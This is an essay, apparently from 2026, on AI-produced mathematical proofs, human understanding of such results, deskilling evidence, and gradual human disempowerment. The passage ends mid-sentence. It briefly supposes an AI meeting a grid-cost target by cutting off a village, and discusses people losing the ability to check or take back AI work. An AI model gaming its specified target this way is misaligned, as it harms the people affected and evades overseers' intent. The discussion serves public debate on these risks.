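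AI can also give people more to discover, as it did when people reused the technique from the unit distance result. Whether it leaves them with more to discover or less may depend mostly on whether they can understand its results well enough to build on them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's Astra model isn't building new branches of mathematics. If that remains true, mathematicians will have plenty to do, but AI has often overcome limits of this sort.

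### Leaving some problems for people

If good problems are limited, people could agree to keep some of them away from AI. In pure mathematics, this might do little harm. Suppose a thousand mathematicians want to work on a problem and nobody needs the answer for anything else. Leaving it to them would harm only those who are curious and don't want to wait. Some of those people are mathematicians themselves. David Hilbert supposedly said that if he woke up after centuries of sleep, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

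It is hard to be sure that nobody will need an answer. In 1940, the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that no one had yet discovered a warlike use for number theory. By the end of the 1970s, number theory was the basis of a new kind of encryption, which armies, banks and nearly everyone else now use. A reserved problem could turn out to be important in the same way, so any agreement would need a way to release it.

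Enforcing the agreement would be even harder. Solving the most famous problems is the best advertising for AI companies, and one company could spoil a problem for everyone by publishing a solution. A company might instead deposit its proof with an institution that would open it only if somebody needed it. Mathematicians would then know the problem had a solution, which would make it a little less mysterious, but they could still have the struggle of finding one themselves.

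A milder option is to let AI solve whatever it can and create prizes or journals for work that people do without it. This would not delay any answers, and it is the option closest to competitive chess. But it would be hard to check that people had worked without AI, because a proof can take five years and nobody can watch a mathematician for that long, as an arbiter watches a five-hour chess game. Mathematicians would have to trust each other, as amateur golfers do when they keep their own scores.

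Reserving medical problems for people, even briefly, would be hard to justify. The same is true of much basic biology, since nobody can tell in advance which odd fact about bacteria will lead to a treatment, as CRISPR did. The best problems to reserve are ones like the remaining conjectures about prime patterns or the exact age of the universe, where a thirty-year delay would probably hurt no one. It seems reasonable to let people who want to solve these themselves try first, provided they are the ones who choose to wait.

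## What is missing when an answer is correct but no person understands it?

If people let an AI work on a problem, it may give them a correct answer that nobody can explain. Whether that matters depends on what an explanation adds.

The sums of the first few odd numbers are 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which are all square numbers. A pupil who hears from a reliable teacher that this pattern never fails knows it is true. She understands why when she draws the numbers as dots. A three-by-three square becomes a four-by-four square if she adds seven dots around two adjacent sides, and each further square needs two more dots than the last one did. She can then work out the sum of the first four even numbers. Each is one more than the matching odd number, so they must add up to 16 + 4 = 20.

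The philosopher Henk de Regt ties scientific understanding to a similar skill. According to *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026), he holds that scientists understand something when they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation.

Mathematicians usually learn that a proof is correct and understand why at the same time, because they check it by working through it. When a computer does the checking, they can know that a result is true without understanding why. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that reading a paper line by line should give a mathematician a deep understanding of why a result is true. He is fairly confident that the Riemann proof is correct because it passed a computer check, but he says he does "not yet" understand it.

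### The four-colour theorem

The first large case of this kind was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border get different colours. Appel and Haken began their 1976 proof by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest one. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, their computer showed that if a certain smaller map can be coloured with four colours, the whole map can be too. Every smaller map can be coloured with four, so the smallest map that needs five can't exist.

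Philosophers and mathematicians argued over whether Appel and Haken had proved the four colour theorem or merely shown it to be true. Heidari and Mohseni think people came to accept the proof partly because its overall strategy was human and they could understand the program that checked the cases. But a reader who asks why four colours are enough still gets the answer that every case works. By contrast, the proof that five colours are enough takes about a page.

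In 1997, another team reduced the number of arrangements to 633, but checking them still required a computer. Perhaps some true statements have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, although nobody has shown that the four color theorem is one of them.

### How much of the Riemann proof people understand

People designed the strategy for the four-colour proof, but mathematicians are having to reconstruct much of the Riemann proof's strategy from its code. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages. The first limits how large certain sums over prime numbers can get. The second shows that there can be no zero to the right of Riemann's line, because it would push those sums above the limit. The third rules out zeros on the left, because a symmetry of the zeta function would give any such zero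 a mirror image on the right. The last two stages are well understood, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

Michael Rubinstein's explanation breaks the basic argument into 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is to build mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. (In a simple version, a multiple of 1,000 strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero.) Techno-Science reports that several intermediate results still lack proofs that researchers can readily follow. Two other write-ups, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, go through the argument step by step, but AI wrote much of them and no independent person has reviewed either in full.

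On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that omits one bound from the arithmetic part of the argument. So people could explain the outline within two weeks, but not yet all of the hardest part. IBTimes Australia reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

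David Manderscheid makes a stronger claim in his CNA commentary, that mathematics loses its value if nobody knows why it is true, because people then can't apply it. That can't be right in general, since anyone could use the Riemann hypothesis to bound the error in a count of primes without following the proof. But they couldn't easily adapt the proof's method to a different problem.

Manderscheid's example illustrates this better. Patients used to spend half an hour or more inside a noisy tube for a magnetic resonance imaging scan. In the mid-2000s, researchers combined ideas from several areas of mathematics to reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements. They needed to understand why those ideas worked to see that the same ideas would work for scanners. The Riemann proof might be useful in the same way within mathematics. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims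 Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Hector Pasten says a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of the subject.

### Theorems as a means

Some mathematicians think the main purpose of mathematics was always understanding, and theorems were the way to get it. William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, wrote in an online answer, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." A reader quoted him in a discussion of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement that mathematicians published in June 2026.

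Thurston had learned this from experience. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he recalls proving a series of major theorems as a young man about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon began leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, though Thurston didn't think the subject was exhausted. He had assumed his colleagues wanted answers, but he came to believe that they wanted to understand the subject for themselves, and his dense papers had not helped them do that. In his later work he spent much more time passing on his way of thinking. Many mathematicians now fear that AI will affect their fields the way one very productive person affected this small one.

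Terence Tao made a similar argument in "Math 2.0", a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI released its manuscripts. According to The Indian Express, he compared open problems to "lighthouses" that help people explore the landscape but aren't the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, so an AI that reaches the solution too soon may cut the exploration short. He said that pursuing solutions alone was "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics".

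In March, Tao had described what might be lost, in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. He said slow human proofs also train experts, reveal new directions and leave a record of failed attempts that others can learn from. He compared AI to cars arriving in a city built for walkers, and wanted planning that would keep mathematics "walkable". In a version of the lecture at Harvard, he proposed that people focus on asking new questions, explaining theorems intuitively and directing the machines, according to Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học*.

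Tao's view has some historical support. Failed attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem helped create a branch of number theory. But most failed attempts on famous problems lead nowhere, and a quick solution can also open new directions, as the unit distance result did. It is hard to say which effect will be larger.

Tao is more worried about other fields. ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来* reports that at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 16 October, he mentioned power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design. An AI could satisfy every condition in a mathematical model and still not do what people wanted. Suppose a country of ten million people tells an AI to cut the cost of its power grid while keeping average power cuts below an hour a year. Leaving a village of 1,000 people without electricity for a month would add only about four minutes to the average. A proof-checker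 could confirm that the plan meets the target, but only somebody who understood the plan would see what was wrong with it.

### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) proposes rules for the profession based on concerns like these. Sixteen scholars, most of them mathematicians, wrote it after a conference at Leiden University. One was Johannes Schmitt, who had reported GPT-5's solution of an open problem the previous December, so the group was not uniformly hostile to AI. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people had signed it by mid-June.

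The text's authors value mathematical proofs because they give certainty and also show why their conclusions are true. They also value a culture in which named people take responsibility for results and anyone can, in principle, check an argument without a company's private knowledge or equipment. In that culture, mathematicians judge work by shared standards and choose their own questions. The authors think AI threatens all of this. They expect researchers to favour problems that AI can solve over problems that matter more, and warn that "broader understanding of the field may be permanently lost".

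They ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, to keep full responsibility for correctness, and to consider whether protecting these values is worth delaying results. They suggest that professional bodies might require people to describe the central arguments of AI-generated proofs. They also want publicly funded laboratories that are independent of industry, and more regulation of AI companies.

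Signing a declaration doesn't commit anyone to much. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports that Christoph Sorger, the union's secretary general, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. The declaration also describes AI as it was in May 2026, and the rule about responsibility has since become harder to apply. Levent Alpöge can take responsibility for publishing the Riemann proof and for the quality of the computer checks, but he can't yet answer a colleague's questions about every step.

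### A world of interpreters

In a one-page story, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined where this might lead (Chiang, 2000). The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. According to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*, it first appeared in *Nature* as "Catching Crumbs from the Table", and Chiang later renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science".

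The superior scientists in the story are "metahumans", whose parents had them genetically altered before birth. They share findings directly between brains, and even the best translations baffle ordinary researchers. Some of those researchers have left science. Others decipher metahuman publications, take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them, or observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. The editorial defends this work because it still adds to what ordinary people know, and because ordinary researchers may notice uses that metahumans miss, such as a therapy that would gradually raise an adult's intelligence to the metahuman level.

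Mathematicians working through Claude's code already do something like the deciphering in Chiang's story, but Claude's proof builds on mathematics that people know, and the mathematicians can ask Claude about it. The metahumans in the story have largely stopped trying to communicate.

### Heidari and Mohseni's test

Heidari and Mohseni want to prevent that outcome without giving up AI's results. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument won't become obsolete when AI improves. The assumption covers only competence, not whether the AI shares human aims.

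They argue that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding in the service of human ends. Understanding is collective when the members of a community grasp everything between them, even if no individual does, and durable when they pass it on to new researchers. People with this understanding can explain a claim, challenge it, and continue the work without depending on a particular AI.

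The reasons for the principle are of different kinds. Understanding is valuable for its own sake, it helps people notice and repair failures, and a society can't govern itself if it can't question the knowledge it acts on. From this comes a test with two parts:

1. Researchers may hand a task to AI only if scientists, as a community, will still be able to explain, defend and challenge the results for themselves, and won't lose the skills they need for this.
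2. Accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The second part applies even to an AI that could predict people's choices perfectly, for the same reason that a correct forecast can't replace an election.

Nobody can see whether a researcher privately asked an AI for an idea. Heidari and Mohseni therefore suggest using examinations, talks and replies to reviewers to test whether people can answer for their work without AI. They disclose that Claude suggested the wording of the principle's definition and of the test, and drafted several passages that they then edited. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can defend every claim.

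They expect AI to produce findings faster than people can absorb them, so they would have authors label AI results as verified or understood, and say when an argument relies on a finding that nobody can explain. Funders would pay researchers to explain such findings, starting with those that would cause serious harm if they failed, those that many other results rely on, and those that affect public decisions.

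When speed is vital, researchers could skip the first part of the test if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives agree democratically, the researchers disclose what they skipped, and the result gets priority for later explanation. The second part would still apply.

### A drug and a proof

Suppose an AI proposes a drug for a fatal disease, a trial shows that it saves eight patients in ten, and no biologist knows how it works. Heidari and Mohseni would accept that the drug works as a verified finding and let doctors prescribe it while researchers looked for the explanation. But the second part of the test requires that people, rather than the AI, chose the disease and decided which side effects were acceptable.

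Knowing how the drug worked could help patients directly, because researchers might then be able to tell in advance which two in ten needed something else. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not show how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. Follow-up work explained why a small daily dose makes blood less likely to clot, which helped establish aspirin as a treatment for people who have had a heart attack. Millions of patients had benefited from aspirin before anyone understood how it worked, so withholding it until then would have been foolish.

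The Riemann proof does well on the second part of the test, because mathematicians had long agreed that the question mattered, but it does less well on the first.

| | The AI's drug, after a good trial | The Riemann proof, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can people explain it? | They know that it works, but not how | The outline, but not all of the hardest part |
| Can they challenge it? | Yes, with further trials | They can check the statement and the code, but can't yet assess all the ideas |
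| Could they carry on without the AI? | They could make the drug, but might struggle to improve it | They could use the theorem, but not yet extend the method reliably |
| Did people set the aim? | Yes, if they chose the disease and judged the side effects | Yes |
| Label | Verified | Verified |

The proof also shows a difficulty with the test. When Alpöge handed work to Claude, he couldn't know whether people would later understand the result. He might not have been allowed to delegate the hardest steps under a strict reading of the test's first part, and then there would have been no proof to explain. The labels are more useful here because mathematicians can apply them after seeing the result and change them as they learn more.

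### Would slower science cost lives?

The most serious objection is that people will die if researchers insist on understanding everything. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that nobody understands once trials have shown that it works. This answers most of the objection. They add that people who don't understand a technology are less able to foresee its failures, and that humanity's survival may depend on being able to rebuild the systems it relies on. The argument about rebuilding is good for a power grid but weak for a single drug.

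They admit that some patients would lose out if money were spent on explaining drugs as well as finding them. If explaining a drug costs as much as finding one, a fund that could find ten drugs can find and explain only five. That might still be a good use of the money if the explanations lead to other treatments, as aspirin's did.

The exception for urgent cases doesn't fully solve this. If the disease kills 100,000 people a year and a democratic decision delays the cure by three months, 25,000 people die in the meantime. A legislature could avoid that delay by setting the rules in advance, but it would have to decide what counts as exceptional, and Heidari and Mohseni set no threshold. Cancer kills about ten million people every year. If that is enough, much of medical research would permanently qualify for the exception; otherwise, patients deserve to hear why.

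### Hasn't understanding always been lost?

Another objection is that AI changes less than it seems to, because scientists have always depended on experts they can't check. Heidari and Mohseni reply that somebody still understands a human expert's answer. Their reply shows that something is missing when nobody understands an AI's answer, but it gives no reason to doubt a reliable answer, and they accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge.

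Another objection is that science loses understanding all the time, since few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that somebody, such as the person who wrote the software, usually still understands the task. Earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can do the whole job, including the criticism that would expose its errors.

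This reply is mostly right, though people preserve knowledge less reliably than it suggests. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians and more than 10,000 pages. Only a few people ever mastered the whole proof, and some of them have spent decades writing a shorter version, partly so that the knowledge isn't lost when they die. An AI could help preserve the proof by explaining it to students.

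### Can the AI explain itself?

If AI can explain its results, the gap between verified and understood findings may be temporary. AI already teaches easier material well. Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) is an interactive guide that Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 wrote for a Yale biologist. It introduces the hypothesis starting from a sum that readers can begin by hand. Explaining a statement from 1859 is much easier than explaining a new proof of it, but AI systems are also helping Rubinstein with the proof.

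The physicist Mario Krenn has better evidence that people can learn from machines. His programs design quantum experiments that people had failed to find, but he and his colleagues used to need weeks to understand why a design worked. In 2021, they introduced Theseus, a program that represents each experiment as a simple graph and removes everything unnecessary. Krenn and Champion report that people can usually understand its solutions immediately. In one case, the researchers recognised the structure behind a solution and extended it themselves to more complicated quantum states.

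Krenn's team got understandable answers by designing the program to produce them. Developers could try the same with mathematics, for instance by rewarding an AI for proofs that students can reuse on a new problem. Testing for reuse would be better than asking readers whether they liked the explanation, because a fluent explanation can make people feel they understand when they don't. This approach may still fail for some theorems, because even the shortest explanation could take a lifetime to learn.

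### Should the AI's own understanding count?

A more radical view is that nothing is missing if the AI understands the answer. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) expect groups of AI agents to become more than instruments in science, which they call "epistemic actors". But they think current language models don't understand concepts as people do, and one of their main fears is that researchers will produce papers they don't understand.

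De Regt's criterion doesn't mention human beings, so in principle an AI could meet it. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain in the Riemann proof looks like the kind of insight he has in mind. But Alpöge hasn't published the exchange, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude saw the answer at once or reached it by a long calculation.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that an AI's understanding wouldn't count toward the aim they defend, because that aim is human understanding. This is true by definition and won't persuade anyone who thinks understanding is valuable in any mind. They accept that AI systems might one day earn a place in the scientific community. Their better argument is that people need their own understanding to question a decision that affects them. If a village loses its electricity and only the AI understands why, for example, the villagers can't use that understanding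 to question the decision.

Krenn and Champion propose a version of the Turing test that judges an AI's understanding by how well it can teach. An AI that passed would give people the understanding they lacked, so for most results it wouldn't matter much whose understanding counted. It would still matter for anything an AI understands but no person can learn. If that were a fact about prime numbers, people would lose little beyond the satisfaction of understanding it, but if it were the reason for a climate plan, they would have to accept or reject the plan without knowing why it was supposed to work.

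## Do people lose skill and control when AI does the solving?

Villagers who want to question a decision about their electricity need at least one person who can read the plan and find any mistakes. People learn to do this by working on such plans themselves. If an AI does all of that work for long enough, there may be nobody left who can check it.

### How the choice to take the work back could disappear

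Suppose a country's hospitals let an AI read all their scans because it makes fewer errors than radiologists. The radiologists practise less, so they get worse at reading scans. The hospitals see little reason to train new ones. As the older radiologists retire, fewer people can tell when the AI has made a mistake, and the hospitals have to trust it more. Eventually the hospitals can't go back to human reading even if they want to.

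That last step could come sooner than people expect. Suppose the country starts with 600 radiologists, evenly spread over 30-year careers, so 20 retire every year. Training a new one takes ten years. Nobody new qualifies after the AI arrives, and then the government changes its mind.

| Training restarts after | Radiologists left at that point | Left when the first new ones qualify |
|---|---|---|
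| 5 years | 500 | 300 |
| 10 years | 400 | 200 |
| 15 years | 300 | 100 |
| 20 years | 200 | 0 |

A government that waits 20 years still has 200 radiologists, but the last of them will retire just as the first new ones qualify. Those 200 would also have to do the teaching, after two decades of hardly reading scans themselves.

These numbers are invented, and a country could avoid the whole sequence by continuing to train people. Researchers have studied the first step, the loss of practice, more than the later ones, and their results are mixed.

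### Learning with an AI's help

Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which AI help made people learn less while saving them no significant time. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, who published it in 2026 as *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code.

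Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas scored 65% or more. But the participants chose how to use it, so the better scorers may have done well because they were keener to learn.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that AI help can get in the way of learning. But the study was small, and because the quiz came straight after the tasks, it can't show what happens over a career. A far stronger AI would probably leave learners even fewer errors to find themselves, which could make the effect larger. The lost skill might also be less useful if the AI's code rarely needed fixing.

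A larger experiment suggests that the design of the AI can prevent much of the harm. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students with a second version, which gave hints instead of answers, did far better in practice than those without a chatbot and about as well on the exam.

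Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor who works at OpenAI, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* that a whole generation of programmers is losing the ability to use debuggers, the tools for finding errors in code. Ryu used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old optimisation problem in about twelve hours, after working on it for more than 40 hours without AI and making no progress. He steered the AI and caught its errors, which he could do because he had learned the subject before such systems existed.

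### Doctors who got used to AI

Experienced people may lose skills too. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland, by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that pointed out possible growths on the screen, but the 19 doctors in the study, all experienced, still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

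If the AI caused this fall, it did so remarkably quickly. But the study was observational and didn't assign patients at random to the earlier or later period, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations, including those with AI. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone a few months earlier. Their skill may have fallen so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, but it seems at least as likely that something else had also changed.

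The study's warning therefore needs to be tested in a proper trial. Its AI only highlighted parts of an image and left everything else to the doctor. If an AI did the whole examination, doctors would get no practice, so their skills might decline more than the study suggests.

Checking an AI also takes skill, and even skilled people find it hard. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When that rating was right, the least experienced readers were correct about 80% of the time and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20% and 45%. A better AI would make such errors less often, so people would have less reason to look for them and less practice at finding them.

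### Go players got better

Professional Go players improved after AI surpassed them. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program to judge the quality of each one. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, but it rose clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be better than earlier ones.

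The program that judged the moves was similar to the ones the players studied, so some of the improvement could be imitation. This is less of a concern because the programs are better at Go than people are. The study also can't show whether players understood the moves or memorized them. A player can memorize a strong opening and still not know how to respond when the opponent departs from it.

Still, this is the only one of these studies in which the AI was already far better than any person at the whole task, and it shows that a superhuman AI doesn't have to make people less skilled. But Go players had unusually good conditions. Tournament rules forbid AI help, so professionals still earn their living by playing unaided. They find out within hours whether they have played well, and anybody can run a strong program at home. A drug company has no comparable reason to make its chemists work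 without AI, and its chemists may wait ten years to learn whether an idea was good.

Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, adds that chess engines gave players everywhere access to high-level preparation, which produced the most globally diverse generation of top players so far. He expects AI for mathematics to become cheaper, as chess engines did, and a phone now plays far better than the supercomputer that beat Kasparov. If he is right, a student far from any famous university could have an excellent teacher, though the Turkish experiment suggests that she would learn more if it sometimes withheld the answer.

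### More papers on fewer topics

Individual scientists could keep all their skills and still collectively become worse at finding things out if they all worked on the same questions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, analyzes 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders more than a year earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and later papers that built on the same AI-assisted work engaged with each other 22% less.

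A narrowing of under 5% is modest, and the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused any of these differences. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may have taken up AI first and would have published more anyway. But if the pattern is real, it will be hard to stop, because each scientist gains from using AI while everybody shares the harm from the narrower range.

Experiments on writing support part of this. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better, but those stories were more similar to each other.

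Most of the AI in Hao's data is older machine learning, which works best with plenty of data, so it probably drew scientists towards subjects that already had a lot. A superintelligence might not need so much data. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the narrowing is evidence about current tools, and that more capable systems might correct for it by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. But somebody would have to ask them to do this. If every laboratory took its questions from the same system, a topic that the system wrongly dismissed could disappear from science.

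### Young researchers

The people who would check AI in 2050 are students now, and many of them are losing the problems they would have learned from. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann worked for about two years on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026). Mathematicians study these gaps to get closer to the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes are exactly two apart. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs are less than 70 million apart. By 2014, mathematicians had cut that number to 246, where it stayed for twelve years. In the summer of 2026, Stadlmann reduced it to 240.

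Stadlmann released her result in late August, partly because of rumours that OpenAI was working on something similar. Within three days, the company Axiom Math had put her ideas into its theorem-proving system and reached 212. OpenAI then reached 186 with GPT-6 Astra. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) described Stadlmann's own work as "AI-free" and explained that the improvement was so small because the novelty was her technique. Chip.pl reports that mathematicians think she could have got close to 212 herself with more time and computing power.

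Mint reports that Terence Tao, who described the case in September, was relieved that Stadlmann had published before AI "contaminated" the problem, but feared for the future of the field. Stadlmann kept her discovery but lost most of the follow-up work that a discovery usually leads to. Such work can be valuable for beginners. Within months of Zhang's 2013 result, James Maynard, who had only just finished his doctorate, found a different method that brought the number down to 600. He later won a Fields Medal, partly for that work. If AI companies had been able to reach 246 in a week, he might never have had the chance to do it.

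Tao also worries that mathematicians will become more secretive. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Students would be hurt most, since they learn a lot from hearing what experienced people are trying and failing to do. Buckmaster accuses AI companies of mining mathematicians' data, including unpublished work, and then competing with them using models that outsiders can't get.

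Other mathematicians share these concerns. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields medallists who think that AI companies harm the mathematical community by using its problems as benchmarks. All these people have a stake in mathematics staying roughly as it was. But if society will need people who can judge what AI produces, the early loss of good training problems also harms others.

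Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, reports that Tao and others want more human-centred teaching and tougher oral examinations. Heidari and Mohseni want new researchers to choose questions, carry out methods and correct their own errors without AI until they are competent, and then to use it more freely. Doctoral students could show their unaided skill by analysing data live in front of examiners or criticising an unfamiliar paper. They also want universities to judge supervisors by how their former students fare rather than by how many papers supervisor and student wrote together.

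These proposals are sensible, but a student who spends three years learning to work unaided will publish less than one who lets AI do everything, and employers who count papers will hire the one who used AI. Heidari and Mohseni know this and want universities to stop rewarding volume, but universities have been trying to do that since long before AI, without much success.

A shortage of problems may be less of an obstacle. Students can learn from questions that somebody has already answered, as medical students learn from old cases, though they might find it harder to care about those questions.

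### People as recipients

A society could keep its skills and still lose control over its future. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes moral agents, who act and take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, whom others can help or harm. Most adults are both. Danaher thinks automation will make people less able and less willing to act as agents, until they mainly receive what machines do for them. This could happen even if the machines are neither hostile nor especially intelligent. He considers it a threat to civilisation because liberal democracy depends on citizens who can take responsibility.

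The studies of programmers and doctors give some support to the claim about ability. The claim about willingness is more doubtful, and the studies didn't test it. Many retired people run charities, sit on councils and vote more often than the young, even though they no longer do their main work.

Yudkowsky's complaint in *Amputation of Destiny*, that people would no longer be the main characters, would apply even to people who stayed busy. He is criticising the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, where people live long, pleasant lives under the care of benevolent AIs called Minds. People can do almost anything they like, but the Minds make the important decisions. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a brilliant games player enters a tournament that decides who rules a cruel empire, and his success helps bring the empire down. He later finds out that the Minds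 had planned this.

Yudkowsky would rather live in the Culture than in many other futures, but he suggests that the first superintelligence should not be a person. It could then protect people without taking the central role in their future, and they could grow more capable at their own pace. Nobody knows how to build such a superintelligence, or how to tell whether an AI is a person.

Few people decide the course of history now, but others can argue with them, vote them out or take their place, whereas nobody in the Culture can grow up to replace a Mind without ceasing to be human.

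*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how people might lose control without anyone deciding they should. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, competition will push institutions to replace people, and institutions will then have less reason to look after them. Laws might not help, because companies that gained from the change could use their wealth to influence them. Each step could look reasonable, no AI would have to rebel, and the result might be permanent.

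A government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has to care whether its citizens are healthy and educated. If it gets 90% of its money from a few AI companies, it has to care more about those companies. Several states that live on oil revenue treat their citizens badly. Norway doesn't, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. This suggests that good institutions can survive without depending on people's work if they are strong before the change begins. But nobody has observed a whole society in which people's work was unnecessary. Even in Norway, citizens still run the government, the police and the oil company.

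### Isn't delegating a choice?

People can exercise agency by handing over a task. A woman who hires a lawyer keeps control of her affairs because she chose the lawyer, can say what she wants, and can find another one. An adult who lets an AI plan her medical treatment could be in much the same position.

This is a good reply while she can still change her mind, but it is weaker when one generation delegates something that the next can't take back, since the children will live with a decision they didn't make. She may also have no real alternative if everyone else uses the AI, as when a patient wants a human radiologist but the hospitals no longer have any.

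Another reply is that people already depend on institutions that almost nobody could run, such as power grids and central banks. But the people who do run them belong to the same society, and they sometimes refuse orders. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces didn't fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. An AI that followed its owner's orders perfectly would remove the protection that such refusals provide.

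People could also use the effort they save for something else. In most countries, the great majority of people once worked the land. Machines made most of that work unnecessary, and the farmers' descendants became nurses, engineers and mathematicians. Few regret lacking their ancestors' farming skills. If AI took over research, people could spend more time on their families, politics or deciding what they wanted the AI to do.

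Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack the crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply send questions to an expert and wait for answers. Georgescu, in *Science Needs Scientists*, similarly ties understanding to skills that scientists gain by taking part in research. If both are right, a society that only chooses aims and leaves the solving to AI will slowly get worse at choosing them. It might still choose well among simple aims, such as curing a disease, but it would struggle to ask for something that nobody had yet imagined.

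### When can people take the work back?

Delegating work is reversible if nobody could stop people from taking it back, and if they could do so soon enough and do the work well enough to avoid serious harm. Some skills are fairly easy to recover. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was better. It started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might attack the satellites. Sextants, textbooks and teachers still existed, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject.

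Other skills are harder to get back. In the 1980s, the United States made a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly all the people who knew it had left. The government spent years and tens of millions of dollars learning to make the material again. The first new batches were faulty because the modern process removed an essential impurity. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written it down.

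Several signs would suggest that people can no longer take a task back from an AI:

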